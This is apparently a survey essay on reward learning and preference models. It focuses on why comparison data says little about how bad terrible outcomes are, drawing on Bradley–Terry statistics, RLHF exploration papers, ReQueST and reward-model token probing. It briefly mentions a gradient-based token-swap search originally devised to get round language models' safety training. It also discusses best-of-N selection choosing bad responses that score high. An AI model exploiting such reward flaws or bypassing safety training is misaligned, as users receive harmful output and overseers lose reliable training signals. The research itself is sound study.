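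Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. Their robot assumes that the designer picked a function that would produce good behaviour on the test maps, and infers which true reward functions would have made that choice sensible. The test maps had no lava, so the designer's choice provides no information about lava, and the robot has to consider rewards for it that range from very good to very bad.

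To stay away from lava, the robot needs to be averse to risk as well as having this uncertainty, because good and bad possibilities can cancel out in an average. It could, for example, judge each route by the worst reward function it still considers possible. Suppose a system must choose for the patient between a day of moderate pain, worth 5, and an unfamiliar treatment. The evidence gives a 90% chance that the treatment is worth 9 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. The treatment's average value is 6.1, so a system that maximised the average would choose it, while one that planned for the worst case would choose the day of pain. The cautious choice is 4 points worse if the treatment is good and 25 points better if it is terrible.

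In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah and colleagues pointed out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase is standing unbroken in the middle of a room, people have probably been walking round it, which suggests that they don't want it broken. A robot can infer this without seeing anyone break a vase or avoid one. The method works best for things that are easy to damage by accident, because an intact vase on a high shelf is weak evidence of anyone's preferences.

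Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a more cautious theoretical agent. It judges each plan by the worst of the world models it still considers plausible, and it can hand control to a human mentor instead of acting. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would very probably never cause a kind of event that had not happened before, so its designers wouldn't have to list the events they feared. The agent would also learn to do roughly as well as its mentor or better, but it would need far too much computation to build.

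A system with this kind of caution can avoid an outcome without learning how bad it is. The lava robot goes round lava, but it would also go round a harmless carpet of flowers if its designer had never tested it on one. Anyone searching such a system's worst-case scores for the outcome people hate most would find many unfamiliar outcomes near the bottom, including some people would enjoy.

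## How many comparisons it takes to learn the low end

A system could ask people about unfamiliar outcomes instead of avoiding them. An interviewer could ask the patient to compare painless death (D) with months of agony (E), and a single answer would almost certainly show which is worse. Learning how much worse by repeating the question would take about two billion answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap can be estimated only from how often people choose the worse outcome, and they hardly ever do when the outcomes are that far apart.

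### The information in one comparison

Suppose the patient compares the same two outcomes n times and picks the better one with probability p. The share of correct picks varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a small error in the share becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the gap. The estimated gap therefore has a standard error, or typical error, of about

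1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

Statisticians call p(1 − p) the information in one comparison. It is highest, at 1/4, when the patient is equally likely to pick either outcome. For a gap of g, it equals 1 / (e^g + 2 + e^−g), which is roughly e^−g when g is large. Each extra point of gap then requires nearly three times as many comparisons for the same precision.

A standard error of 0.5 takes 4 / (p(1 − p)) comparisons. With the patient's utilities as scores, that comes to:

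| Pair | Gap | Chance of picking the worse one | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full recovery, an ordinary day) | 2 | 1 in 8 | 38 |
| C and D (a day of moderate pain, painless death) | 5 | 1 in 150 | 600 |
| A and D (full recovery, painless death) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |
| D and E (painless death, months of agony) | 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1.9 billion |

Each row gives roughly the number of comparisons it takes to see four or five mistakes. Collecting the number in the last row would take about 60 years at one answer a second, day and night.

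### Order is cheap if the question is direct

A single comparison settles the order of D and E only if it compares them directly. D beats an ordinary day (B) about once in 3,000 comparisons, and E does so about once in 1.4 trillion. If the data compare D and E only with B, 100 comparisons of each would probably give no evidence of which is worse.

After 15,000 comparisons of each, D would have about five wins and E none. That is fairly good evidence that E is worse than D, but almost no evidence about how bad E is. Having no wins shows, with 95% confidence, only that E's score is below about −0.5, and its true score is −20.

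Inferring a preference between two options from comparisons with a third is also fragile when those comparisons are nearly certain. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example in which people prefer i to k 99% of the time and j to k 98% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they should then prefer i to j 67% of the time. Now suppose two trained models each get the 99% figure wrong by about one percentage point, one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. The first predicts that people prefer i to j 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%). The second predicts that i and j are about equally good. In this example, i and j are good and k is bad. The formula is symmetric, so two terrible outcomes that people have compared only with an ordinary day would be just as hard to rank.

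If the patient never makes a mistake, widening the gap between the two scores always makes the answers more likely, so no finite gap fits them best. Training will keep pushing the scores apart, and the final gap depends on when the developers stop training and on any penalty for large scores.

Even two billion answers might not show how much a difference between responses matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two pairs of responses. In the first pair, one response has an obvious spelling mistake and the other doesn't. In the second, one gives dangerously wrong medical advice and the other gives accurate advice. People would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. The error rate may depend more on how obvious a difference is than on how much it matters.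 Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real data sets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which isn't enough to calculate an error rate for that pair.

### Making the size measurable

A gamble avoids the problem by replacing a huge gap between the options with a small one. The patient, as before, is indifferent between certain death and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of full recovery and a one-third chance of agony, so they are equally likely to choose either, and each answer gives as much information as possible. If agony were three points worse than the interviewer thought, the gamble would be one point worse, and the patient's answers would shift noticeably.

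If the patient is as noisy about gambles as about plain outcomes, and the interviewer already knows the scores of A and D, then 144 answers are enough to place E to within a standard error of 0.5. Other questions cost more:

| Question | Answers needed to place E |
|---|---|
| Death, or a gamble with a 1/3 chance of agony | 144 |
| Death, or a gamble with a 1/2 chance of agony | 2,400 |
| An ordinary day, or a gamble with a 1/15 chance of agony | 3,600 |
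| Death or agony, through nine outcomes in between | 3,800 |
| Death or agony, directly | 1.9 billion |

Every gamble in the table offers full recovery as the good result. The second takes more comparisons than the first because the patient nearly always turns it down, since it is clearly worse than death. An interviewer can avoid this by adjusting the odds, as in the standard gamble. The third has balanced odds, but the chance of agony is so small that even a large change in E's value barely changes the value of the gamble.

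The method in the fourth row needs no gambles. It uses a ladder of nine outcomes between D and E, each two points worse than the one before, and the patient compares only neighbours. This requires few comparisons, but someone has to think of nine different outcomes worse than death and describe each one.

Whitfill and Slocum measured the size of preferences with money instead. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, they asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. This took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. People said they would pay a lot, for example, to replace an error message with a proper list of data structures, but little to make an accurate answer about nuclear families slightly more formal. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. However, nobody actually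 paid, and money would reach a limit in measuring agony, much as the time trade-off does, because people can't offer more than they have.

### Why training concentrates on the high end

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies online training of language models, in which a model keeps writing new responses and a judge keeps comparing them. For every earlier algorithm, the number of comparisons that guaranteed a nearly optimal model also grew exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

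Part of the trouble is that several of those algorithms compare a response from the current model with one from the starting model. Once the current model is much better, it nearly always wins, even if its responses are still far from the best. The comparisons then contain almost no information about how to improve it.

Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that trains a model against a fixed opponent for a while, makes the trained model the next opponent, and repeats. They prove that even a poor opponent lets the model improve by some fixed amount, so after about R_max rounds the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be close. The number of comparisons needed then grows with the seventh power of R_max. That is still steep, but doubling R_max from 30 to 60 multiplies the seventh power by 128 and e^R_max by about ten trillion.

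Chen and colleagues also tested how the choice of opponent affects an 8-billion-parameter model, using a reward model as the judge. After three rounds, a model trained on comparisons between its own responses beat the starting model 91% of the time, and one trained on comparisons between its responses and the starting model's did so 89% of the time. The two models' average rewards differed much more than these win rates. They conclude that the second model had learned to beat the starting model and then stopped improving.

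Their method is a ladder like the one between death and agony, but it only goes up. Each round moves the comparisons closer to the best responses, so the final data contain a lot about the difference between good and excellent responses and hardly anything about which of two terrible responses is worse. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't favour the top. A developer could learn about the low end with just as few comparisons by using each round's losers as the next round's opponents, but has no reason to if they only want good responses.

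*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) encourages a model to try kinds of response that past comparisons have covered poorly. This probably produces some data about bad responses. But the method is meant to find responses that might be good, so there is little reason to return to a kind of response once it is clearly bad. The margin of error in the paper's guarantee is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest gap it allows, so it too grows exponentially with that gap.

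Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming that rewards have a small range. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can do well without special exploration, even if it always compares its responses with the starting model's. The proof requires a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under Bradley–Terry, people would then prefer the worst possible response to the best one 27% of the time. That might be realistic when people compare two drafts of a letter, but not when they compare recovery with agony.

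### Is the high end enough?

If the aim is only to produce good responses, a lack of data about bad ones may do little harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this argument mathematically. They suppose that the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model may put the responses in the wrong order but spreads its scores in the same way. Training then produces an average true reward of

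∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

Here t(u) is the true reward of a response that the reward model scores at u, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The factor e^(u/β) gives high-scoring responses far more weight than low-scoring ones. If β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.008%. A perfect reward model would give an average true reward of 0.9. Reversing the ranking within the top tenth would lower that average by about 0.01, while doing the same within the bottom tenth would lower it by about a millionth.

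The paper's simulations support this. When a reward model ranked the top 10% of responses correctly and got the rest wrong, the trained model's win rate against the starting model still came close to the optimum under moderately strong training. Errors at the top led to results that looked acceptable under light training but collapsed as training continued.

*Chasing the Tail* also tested the idea on real models, using rubrics, which are weighted checklists for scoring responses. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and then refined it by looking for differences between pairs of responses. Some pairs came from a good model and others from a better one, which the paper calls "great". The table shows how often the trained model beat a stronger version of itself, with GPT-4.1 also as the judge:

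| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great and varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the cleanest, because the last row mixes several changes, including more pairs. Rubrics from great pairs were better at judging strong responses and slightly worse at judging weak ones. In the health prompts, good pairs, whose responses are weaker, more often led GPT-4.1 to add penalties and prohibitions, while great pairs more often led it to split a complex criterion into parts.

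### What an even spread leaves out

The theorem requires some knowledge of bad responses, because a reward model can rank the top responses correctly only if it keeps bad ones out of the top. In the simulation with errors at the bottom, the reward model mixes up bad responses only with one another, so it still gives all of them low scores.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is always true of ranks, so the theorem is a good guide to win rates. But a win rate counts a catastrophic response as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

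Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses causes a catastrophe worth −10,000, while the rest are still worth between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, the result depends on where the reward model places the catastrophes:

| Place in the reward model's ranking | Frequency after training | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.005 |
| Middle | 1 in 15,000 | 0.7 |
| Top | 1 in 100 | 100 |

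Moving the catastrophes from the bottom to the middle changes the win rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it cancels most of the 0.9 that the other responses earn. To prevent this, the reward model has to recognise catastrophes and score them very low, but it doesn't have to identify the worst one. It would need rough estimates of how bad they are to determine when a small chance of one is worth taking, as in the argument from risk.

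Poor data about bad outcomes can also make the top of the ranking less reliable. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The paper proves that if scores are noisiest for the worst responses, choosing this way from enough candidates can be worse than picking one at random.

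Suppose half of all responses are good, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with scores that average −1 and have a standard deviation of 3. Most good responses outscore most bad ones. But among responses that score above 4, the bad ones outnumber the good ones by 35 to 1, so a system that picks the best of 64 will usually pick a bad one. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, selection got worse with more candidates even though the scores had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. In their tests of real reward models, failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all of these failures involved writing code.

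If a reward model has seen few comparisons of bad outcomes, its scores for those outcomes might well be the noisiest. Collecting comparisons only among good responses could therefore allow some bad responses to get top scores, unless they are caught and corrected during training.

### Asking about bad outcomes without causing them

Researchers can fill the gap by showing people bad outcomes that haven't happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. It first learns a simulator of the environment. It then searches the simulator for four kinds of behaviour to show the user:

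- behaviour that the reward model is unsure about
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the model mistakes for good
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the model has the right idea of what is unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a trap. It started far from the trap during training, so methods that learned from its actual movements had no data on the trap and failed 75% of the time when the agent later started near it. ReQueST collected users' labels for the trap without sending the agent there. It learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never fell in. The users in these experiments were simulated and always gave the correct label.

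*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, where the task was to collect apples without falling off the edge, and another 10 hours drawing curves to rate simulated clips. Training the resulting agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than training an ordinary one, and most of those were accidents by the contractors. Removing these accidents from the data made no significant difference to the trained agent's safety.

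More recent work makes bad outcomes easier to generate. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot simulator that produces realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object, even after fine-tuning only on successful attempts. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person drove a simulated car for about five minutes, deliberately going off the road at times, then spent about an hour comparing 500 pairs of clips from those drives. Marking clips as unsafe made the car leave the road significantly less often than comparisons alone did, though it also drove more slowly.

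Wrong answers about those few unsafe clips did more harm than wrong answers about safe ones. The car still drove fairly well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it coped with errors in up to about 10% of them and broke down beyond 15%.

All these methods teach a system to recognise bad outcomes, but measure very little about how bad they are. Reddy and colleagues gave every unsafe state the same reward, which they set by hand. The curves in the apple task couldn't go below −1. Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of −5 and −10 for falling when training an ordinary agent for comparison, but the training failed to converge.

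In the basic version of the car experiment, two unsafe clips counted as a tie, however different they were. If both clips were safe, the preferred one got a label of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points in the Bradley–Terry model. If only one was safe, the safe one got a label of 1, which corresponds to no finite gap. Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a version that distinguishes hitting another car from hitting a pothole or driving on grass, but the designer still chooses how much weight each gets.

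Searching for the lowest predicted reward is a working example of using a model to find the worst outcome. At first, the search finds whatever the model wrongly considers worst. Each time a person corrects the result, the next search should get closer to what people want to avoid, at least among outcomes the simulator can show.

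## What trained reward models say about the best and the worst

ReQueST searched small simulated worlds for the behaviour its model scored lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar search on ten publicly available reward models built for training language models, described in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a scrap of computer code. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

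Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to "love", and the other two gave it to "life" and "freedom". Below first place, the lists had less in common. One model's top twenty included "opportunity" and "discovery", and another's included code such as "InterruptedException". The bottom of the lists varied even more. One small Gemma-based model's lowest answers included murderers, rape, Hitler and many slurs. A Llama-based model from the same developer mostly had code there, such as ".assertFalse". The model that ranked highest of the ten on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had "assaults" among its twenty lowest answers, but also "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced". Another model's twenty lowest included both "Democrats" and "Republicans".

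A reward model scores how good a reply is, not how good the thing named in the reply is. "Semesters" and "cancer" are both terrible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so training gives the model little reason to score them differently, even though presumably nobody thinks semesters are among the worst things in the world.

Scores can differ widely even between equally good replies. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a popular reward model to score answers to a prompt asking for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't win that year. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that people would pick Farah over Djokovic about once in 66 million comparisons.

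### "Best" is not the inverse of "worst"

Christian and colleagues also had the models score tokens as answers to two questions, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst. Some tokens scored well on one question and badly on the other, as they would if the models treated "worst" as the opposite of "best". But many others scored badly on both, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as your own.

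One way to understand this is that each score mixes two things: how suitable a word is as an answer to any question of this kind, and how good the thing it names is. Here are some made-up scores:

| Answer | Score for "best" | Score for "worst" | Sum | "Best" minus "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 4 | −6 | −2 | 10 |
| Depends | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Cancer | −8 | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| A scrap of code | −11 | −11 | −22 | 0 |

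The code has the lowest score for "best", but only because it is a bad answer to any question. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect, and cancer then ranks lowest.

When Christian and colleagues did this subtraction with the real scores, the lowest-ranked words were much more recognisable as things people dread. War or warfare was among the lowest twenty for nine of the ten models, and murder, genocide, abuse and cancer were common too. One model's lowest twenty included "Holocaust" and a fragment of "Auschwitz". The reward models therefore contained a lot of information about what people dread, but looking only at the lowest-scoring answers to the "best" question would have missed much of it.

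The question's wording also changed how finely the models distinguished between words. Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and measured how much a model's score changed with each step. For "greatest", scores changed faster among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and for "best" in nine. For "worst", scores changed faster among negative words on average, but only five models showed this pattern. Human choices also depend on wording, as in Shafir's custody problem. Most of the models' apparent insensitivity to bad things seems to come from the wording of the question, although the weaker result for "worst" suggests that some of it has another cause.

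Christian and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. That is possible, but they didn't test it by training a model on answers to the opposite question. When raters compare only two responses, the two questions should usually produce the same data.

They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was clearest for "worst", appearing in eight of the ten models. A rare form of suffering might therefore score lower as an answer to "worst" than a milder but more familiar one.

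### Comparison with human rankings

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, and asks which they rank higher. They collected 1,805,124 comparisons from 12,515 users, covering 7,530 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

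The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ (tau). It is 1 if two rankings order every pair of items the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

| Items compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.29 | about 65% |
| The 100 that people ranked highest | 0.19 | about 60% |
| The 100 that people ranked lowest | 0.08 | about 54% |

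Among the lowest hundred, the models did only slightly better than chance. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it much higher.

This evidence that reward models learn more about the high end than the low end is weaker than it looks. With 100 items, chance typically moves τ by about 0.07. If a single model were equally good at both ends, a difference as large as the one between 0.19 and 0.08 would still appear about a quarter of the time. Ten models provide somewhat firmer evidence than one, but their results are too correlated to count as ten separate tests.

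A bigger problem is that all hundred of the lowest-ranked items are bad answers to "greatest ever", so the question gives little basis for ranking them against each other. Christian and colleagues tried two other wordings on these items, but both were also positive. Asking for the worst item on the list would test the low end much more fairly and would be easy to do.

The human ranking has its own peculiarities. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and some items had appeared in only six comparisons. Visitors also seem to have ranked things partly by importance. They put the universe first and gravity seventh, whereas the models put both around 320th on average. Half of the models put unconditional love first, which is arguably a better answer to the question they faced. (One of the others chose "Sports bra".)

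A few disagreements are harder to excuse. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. Names of ethnic, religious and sexual minorities also got low scores as answers to both "best" and "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that these names appear unusually often in the harmful responses that raters reject, so the models learn to give low scores to any reply that contains them. It would be seriously misleading to treat such a model's lowest-scoring answers as a list of what people hate.

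### The lowest-scoring longer answers

Nobody can score every possible long answer, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion answers of just two tokens. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted a method other researchers had invented to get around language models' safety training. It starts with some text and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to find swaps likely to lower the score. They ran it on the small Gemma-based model whose lowest-scoring single tokens had included "murderers" and "Hitler".

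Some of the lowest-scoring two-token answers still referred to people. The one for "best" named the sexual abuse of children, and those for "greatest" and "worst" each combined a fragment of code with the word "Jews". From three tokens on, the answers were mostly code, and the longest were entirely code and formatting marks. In one run, the search started with a string of words such as "love", "hope" and "bliss" and ended with fragments of code that scored −16.25, compared with about −9.6 for the model's lowest-scoring single token.

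The lowest-scoring answers to "worst thing ever" were also code. The highest-scoring answers the search found were "regret" and "despair" when the question asked for one word. Without that limit, they included garbled statements that the matter was debatable.

Here the search ended at what the model scores lowest instead of what people would hate most. Strings of broken code are unlike almost anything that raters compare, so the model's scores for them are extrapolations. This isn't very reassuring, because the search could use any token, and someone could restrict it to readable sentences or subtract the scores for "worst" from the scores for "best".

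All these results come from fairly small reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on language models from 2024. Newer ones may well be better. Viswanathan and colleagues report that the best models now agree with people's judgements 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its harder successor. But these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can pick the better response. A model could get a perfect score without being able to tell which of two terrible responses was worse.

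### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Some of what a reward model scores highly comes from the language model it is built on. Several of the same researchers studied this in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They then compared scores for words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with scores for words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

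On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed, as you would expect if "worst" meant the opposite of "best". But the differences didn't reverse for every kind of value. For example, words about authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models on both kinds of question, and words about loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based models on both.

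The difference between agency and communion was present in the language models before any training on human preferences. To test whether preference data would remove it, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data. The gap narrowed during training, but the two came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese language model, still differed from both after that many. Another team's pair of models kept a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

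If it takes 100,000 comparisons to change how a reward model scores common words like "love" and "freedom", comparisons of ordinary responses will probably do little to change how it scores months of agony. Its scores for outcomes that the data barely cover are likely to depend mostly on the language model it was built on, so whether it has learned what people fear most depends largely on what that language model has learned.

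### What language models have learned about bad outcomes

The appendix to the 2025 study lists the words that several Gemma language models were most likely to produce in answer to the same questions. Before any fine-tuning, the largest model's top twenty words for the worst thing ever included "Death", "War", "Hitler", "Genocide", "Murder" and "Cancer". Its top twenty for the best thing ever included "Love", "Happiness", "Chocolate" and "Pizza". These probabilities reflect what people tend to write, which is only a rough guide to how bad they think something is.

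In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate words and pictures that people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with the human averages. Across the models, agreement was highest for happiness, but GPT-4o did nearly as well on the negative emotions. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), language models estimated how positive or negative English words are, and their estimates had correlations above 0.9 with newly collected human ratings.

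These figures cover the whole range from pleasant to unpleasant, so they include easy distinctions, such as telling a funeral from a birthday party. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, with an overall correlation of 0.9 and equally large errors everywhere, the correlation within either the lowest-rated or the highest-rated tenth of items would be only about 0.65, because the items in each group differ much less from one another. Ogg and colleagues also had to leave out any item that triggered a model's content filter, and those were probably some of the most disturbing ones.

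Language models may process good and bad news in different layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small models good and bad news, such as being accepted to or rejected from a PhD programme. Venkatesh copied each model's internal activity from one message to another, one layer at a time, to find where the news most influenced the reply. This was usually 14–27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53–66% for good news. The models' replies shifted in the right direction for 86–95% of the bad news and 79–92% of the good news, so the bad news was no harder for them. However, most of the words counted as a negative reply were neutral, such as "okay" and "noted", and a PhD rejection is much milder than agony.

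Models' judgments of how bad something is, as opposed to whether it is bad, depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. When they rated one amount at a time, the size of the loss made little difference, and the fitted curves imply that they would rate losing £10 at most 2.3 times as bad as losing £1. Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally strongly. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at about 50 and equally large losses at about −26.

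Both patterns mostly disappeared when two of the models rated all the amounts together. They then rated losing £10 as seven to ten times as bad as losing £1, and no longer rated gains as stronger than losses. The models were rating how the outcomes would feel to themselves, not to a user, and the stakes were tiny. Still, if a developer wants a language model to estimate how much worse one terrible outcome is than another, presenting them side by side would probably work better.

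Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, had language models compare mistakes using best–worst scaling. A Bradley–Terry model turned the judges' choices into a penalty for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions, and human annotators checked a selection. The researchers then tested whether 20 language models were suitably careful about when to answer. If a model loses 2 points for declining a question and earns 1 for a correct answer, it should answer a question with a 5-point penalty for a mistake if it is at least 50% sure. If the penalty is 50 points, it should be at least 94% sure.

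Models that were better at solving problems did not reliably score higher overall. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had an answer, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but its overall score was slightly lower. It was more willing to answer questions that had no proper answer, and it lost heavily on questions where mistakes carried large penalties. Since language models set those penalties, such models may be able to rank bad outcomes but not use the ranking when they decide whether to answer.

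## Learning from what people reject

Reward models and the methods that improve them seem to capture more about good outcomes than about terrible ones. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should still focus on what people reject, because it is simpler than what they want. If Cheng is right, a system could learn what people reject without first learning what they prefer. Cheng reports no new experiments but offers an explanation for other researchers' results, mostly from training that penalises bad responses and never rewards good ones.

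### The case for prohibitions

When annotators say which of two responses is better, their answer depends on who is asking, what that person already knows and what they plan to do with the response. These considerations also affect one another, since the right amount of detail, for example, depends on the reader's expertise and changes what counts as concise. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons could capture all this, so models learn shortcuts such as agreeing with the user, which annotators tend to like.

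According to Cheng, asking what is wrong with a response produces simpler answers. Prohibitions are supposed to be:

- discrete, so that a response either breaks one or doesn't
- independent, so that one prohibition's validity doesn't depend on the others
- checkable without knowing everything else people prefer
- stable, so that what is wrong in one context is wrong in every context

If so, learning from rejections should converge, because each new prohibition can only shrink the set of allowed responses. Cheng argues that after enough prohibitions, anything left will be roughly acceptable. Comparisons don't narrow the set in this way, because people may prefer A to B in one context and B to A in another.

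Cheng also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample refutes a general claim that no number of confirming cases could prove. "There is nothing wrong with this letter" is a general claim, and a single mistake refutes it. So an annotator can often confidently reject a letter without being able to describe the best possible one. Prohibitions may also be easier to agree on. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) proposed building safety rules on rights not to be harmed, partly because international regulation needs principles that many people accept.

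### Objections to the premises

The premises fit spelling mistakes and false statements fairly well, but fit harm much less well, because whether words are harmful can depend on the context. For example, "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult but dangerous for a child.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) gives a more precise example, with two photographs of a lifting sling and two requests. If the photograph shows a damaged sling, the risk label is 1 when the user wants to lift something and 0 when the user wants to teach a lesson with no load. With the other photograph, the label is 0 for both requests. The effect of changing the request therefore depends on the photograph, the same kind of dependence that Cheng attributes to preferences.

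Checking for harm is also less reliable than the argument assumes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a language model twelve versions of the instructions for judging other models' responses. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation across models came from rewording that left the structure of the instructions unchanged. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), judges did better on a set of novel prompts when they also received an explanation of the user's request, but the explanation made no significant difference on a multilingual set.

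Harm can also be a matter of degree. OpenAI moved away from all-or-nothing refusals because they worked badly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the replacement, which penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity.

Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose a doctor must never give a dangerous dose of painkillers and never leave a patient in untreated agony. If only a dangerous dose would relieve the pain, every option breaks a rule. The set of allowed options has shrunk steadily, as Cheng says it should, but now it is empty. The list of prohibitions doesn't help the doctor decide which violation is worse.

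Even when prohibitions don't conflict, adding more of them may still leave unacceptable responses in the allowed set. If the list omits some kind of harm, a thousand other prohibitions may not exclude it. Comparisons also narrow the possibilities, because each one counts against the reward functions that disagree with it. Two comparisons from different contexts conflict only if the learner ignores the context, and ignoring it would cause the same problem with prohibitions.

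A rejection also doesn't usually show which part of a response was at fault. Christian and colleagues use this to explain why reward models gave low scores to the names of minorities. Asking annotators what is wrong with a response would help, but an annotator who likes agreement may well list disagreement as a fault.

Cheng accepts that prohibitions are not enough for helpfulness, creativity or tone. He proposes using them for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and learning the rest from preferences. This is easier to defend than replacing preferences altogether, though the objections about context and severity are strongest for safety.

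### Training only on wrong answers

The most striking evidence for Cheng's view comes from training models on math problems. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 problems. The models wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right (+1) or wrong (−1). One version of the training used only the right solutions, and another used only the wrong ones.

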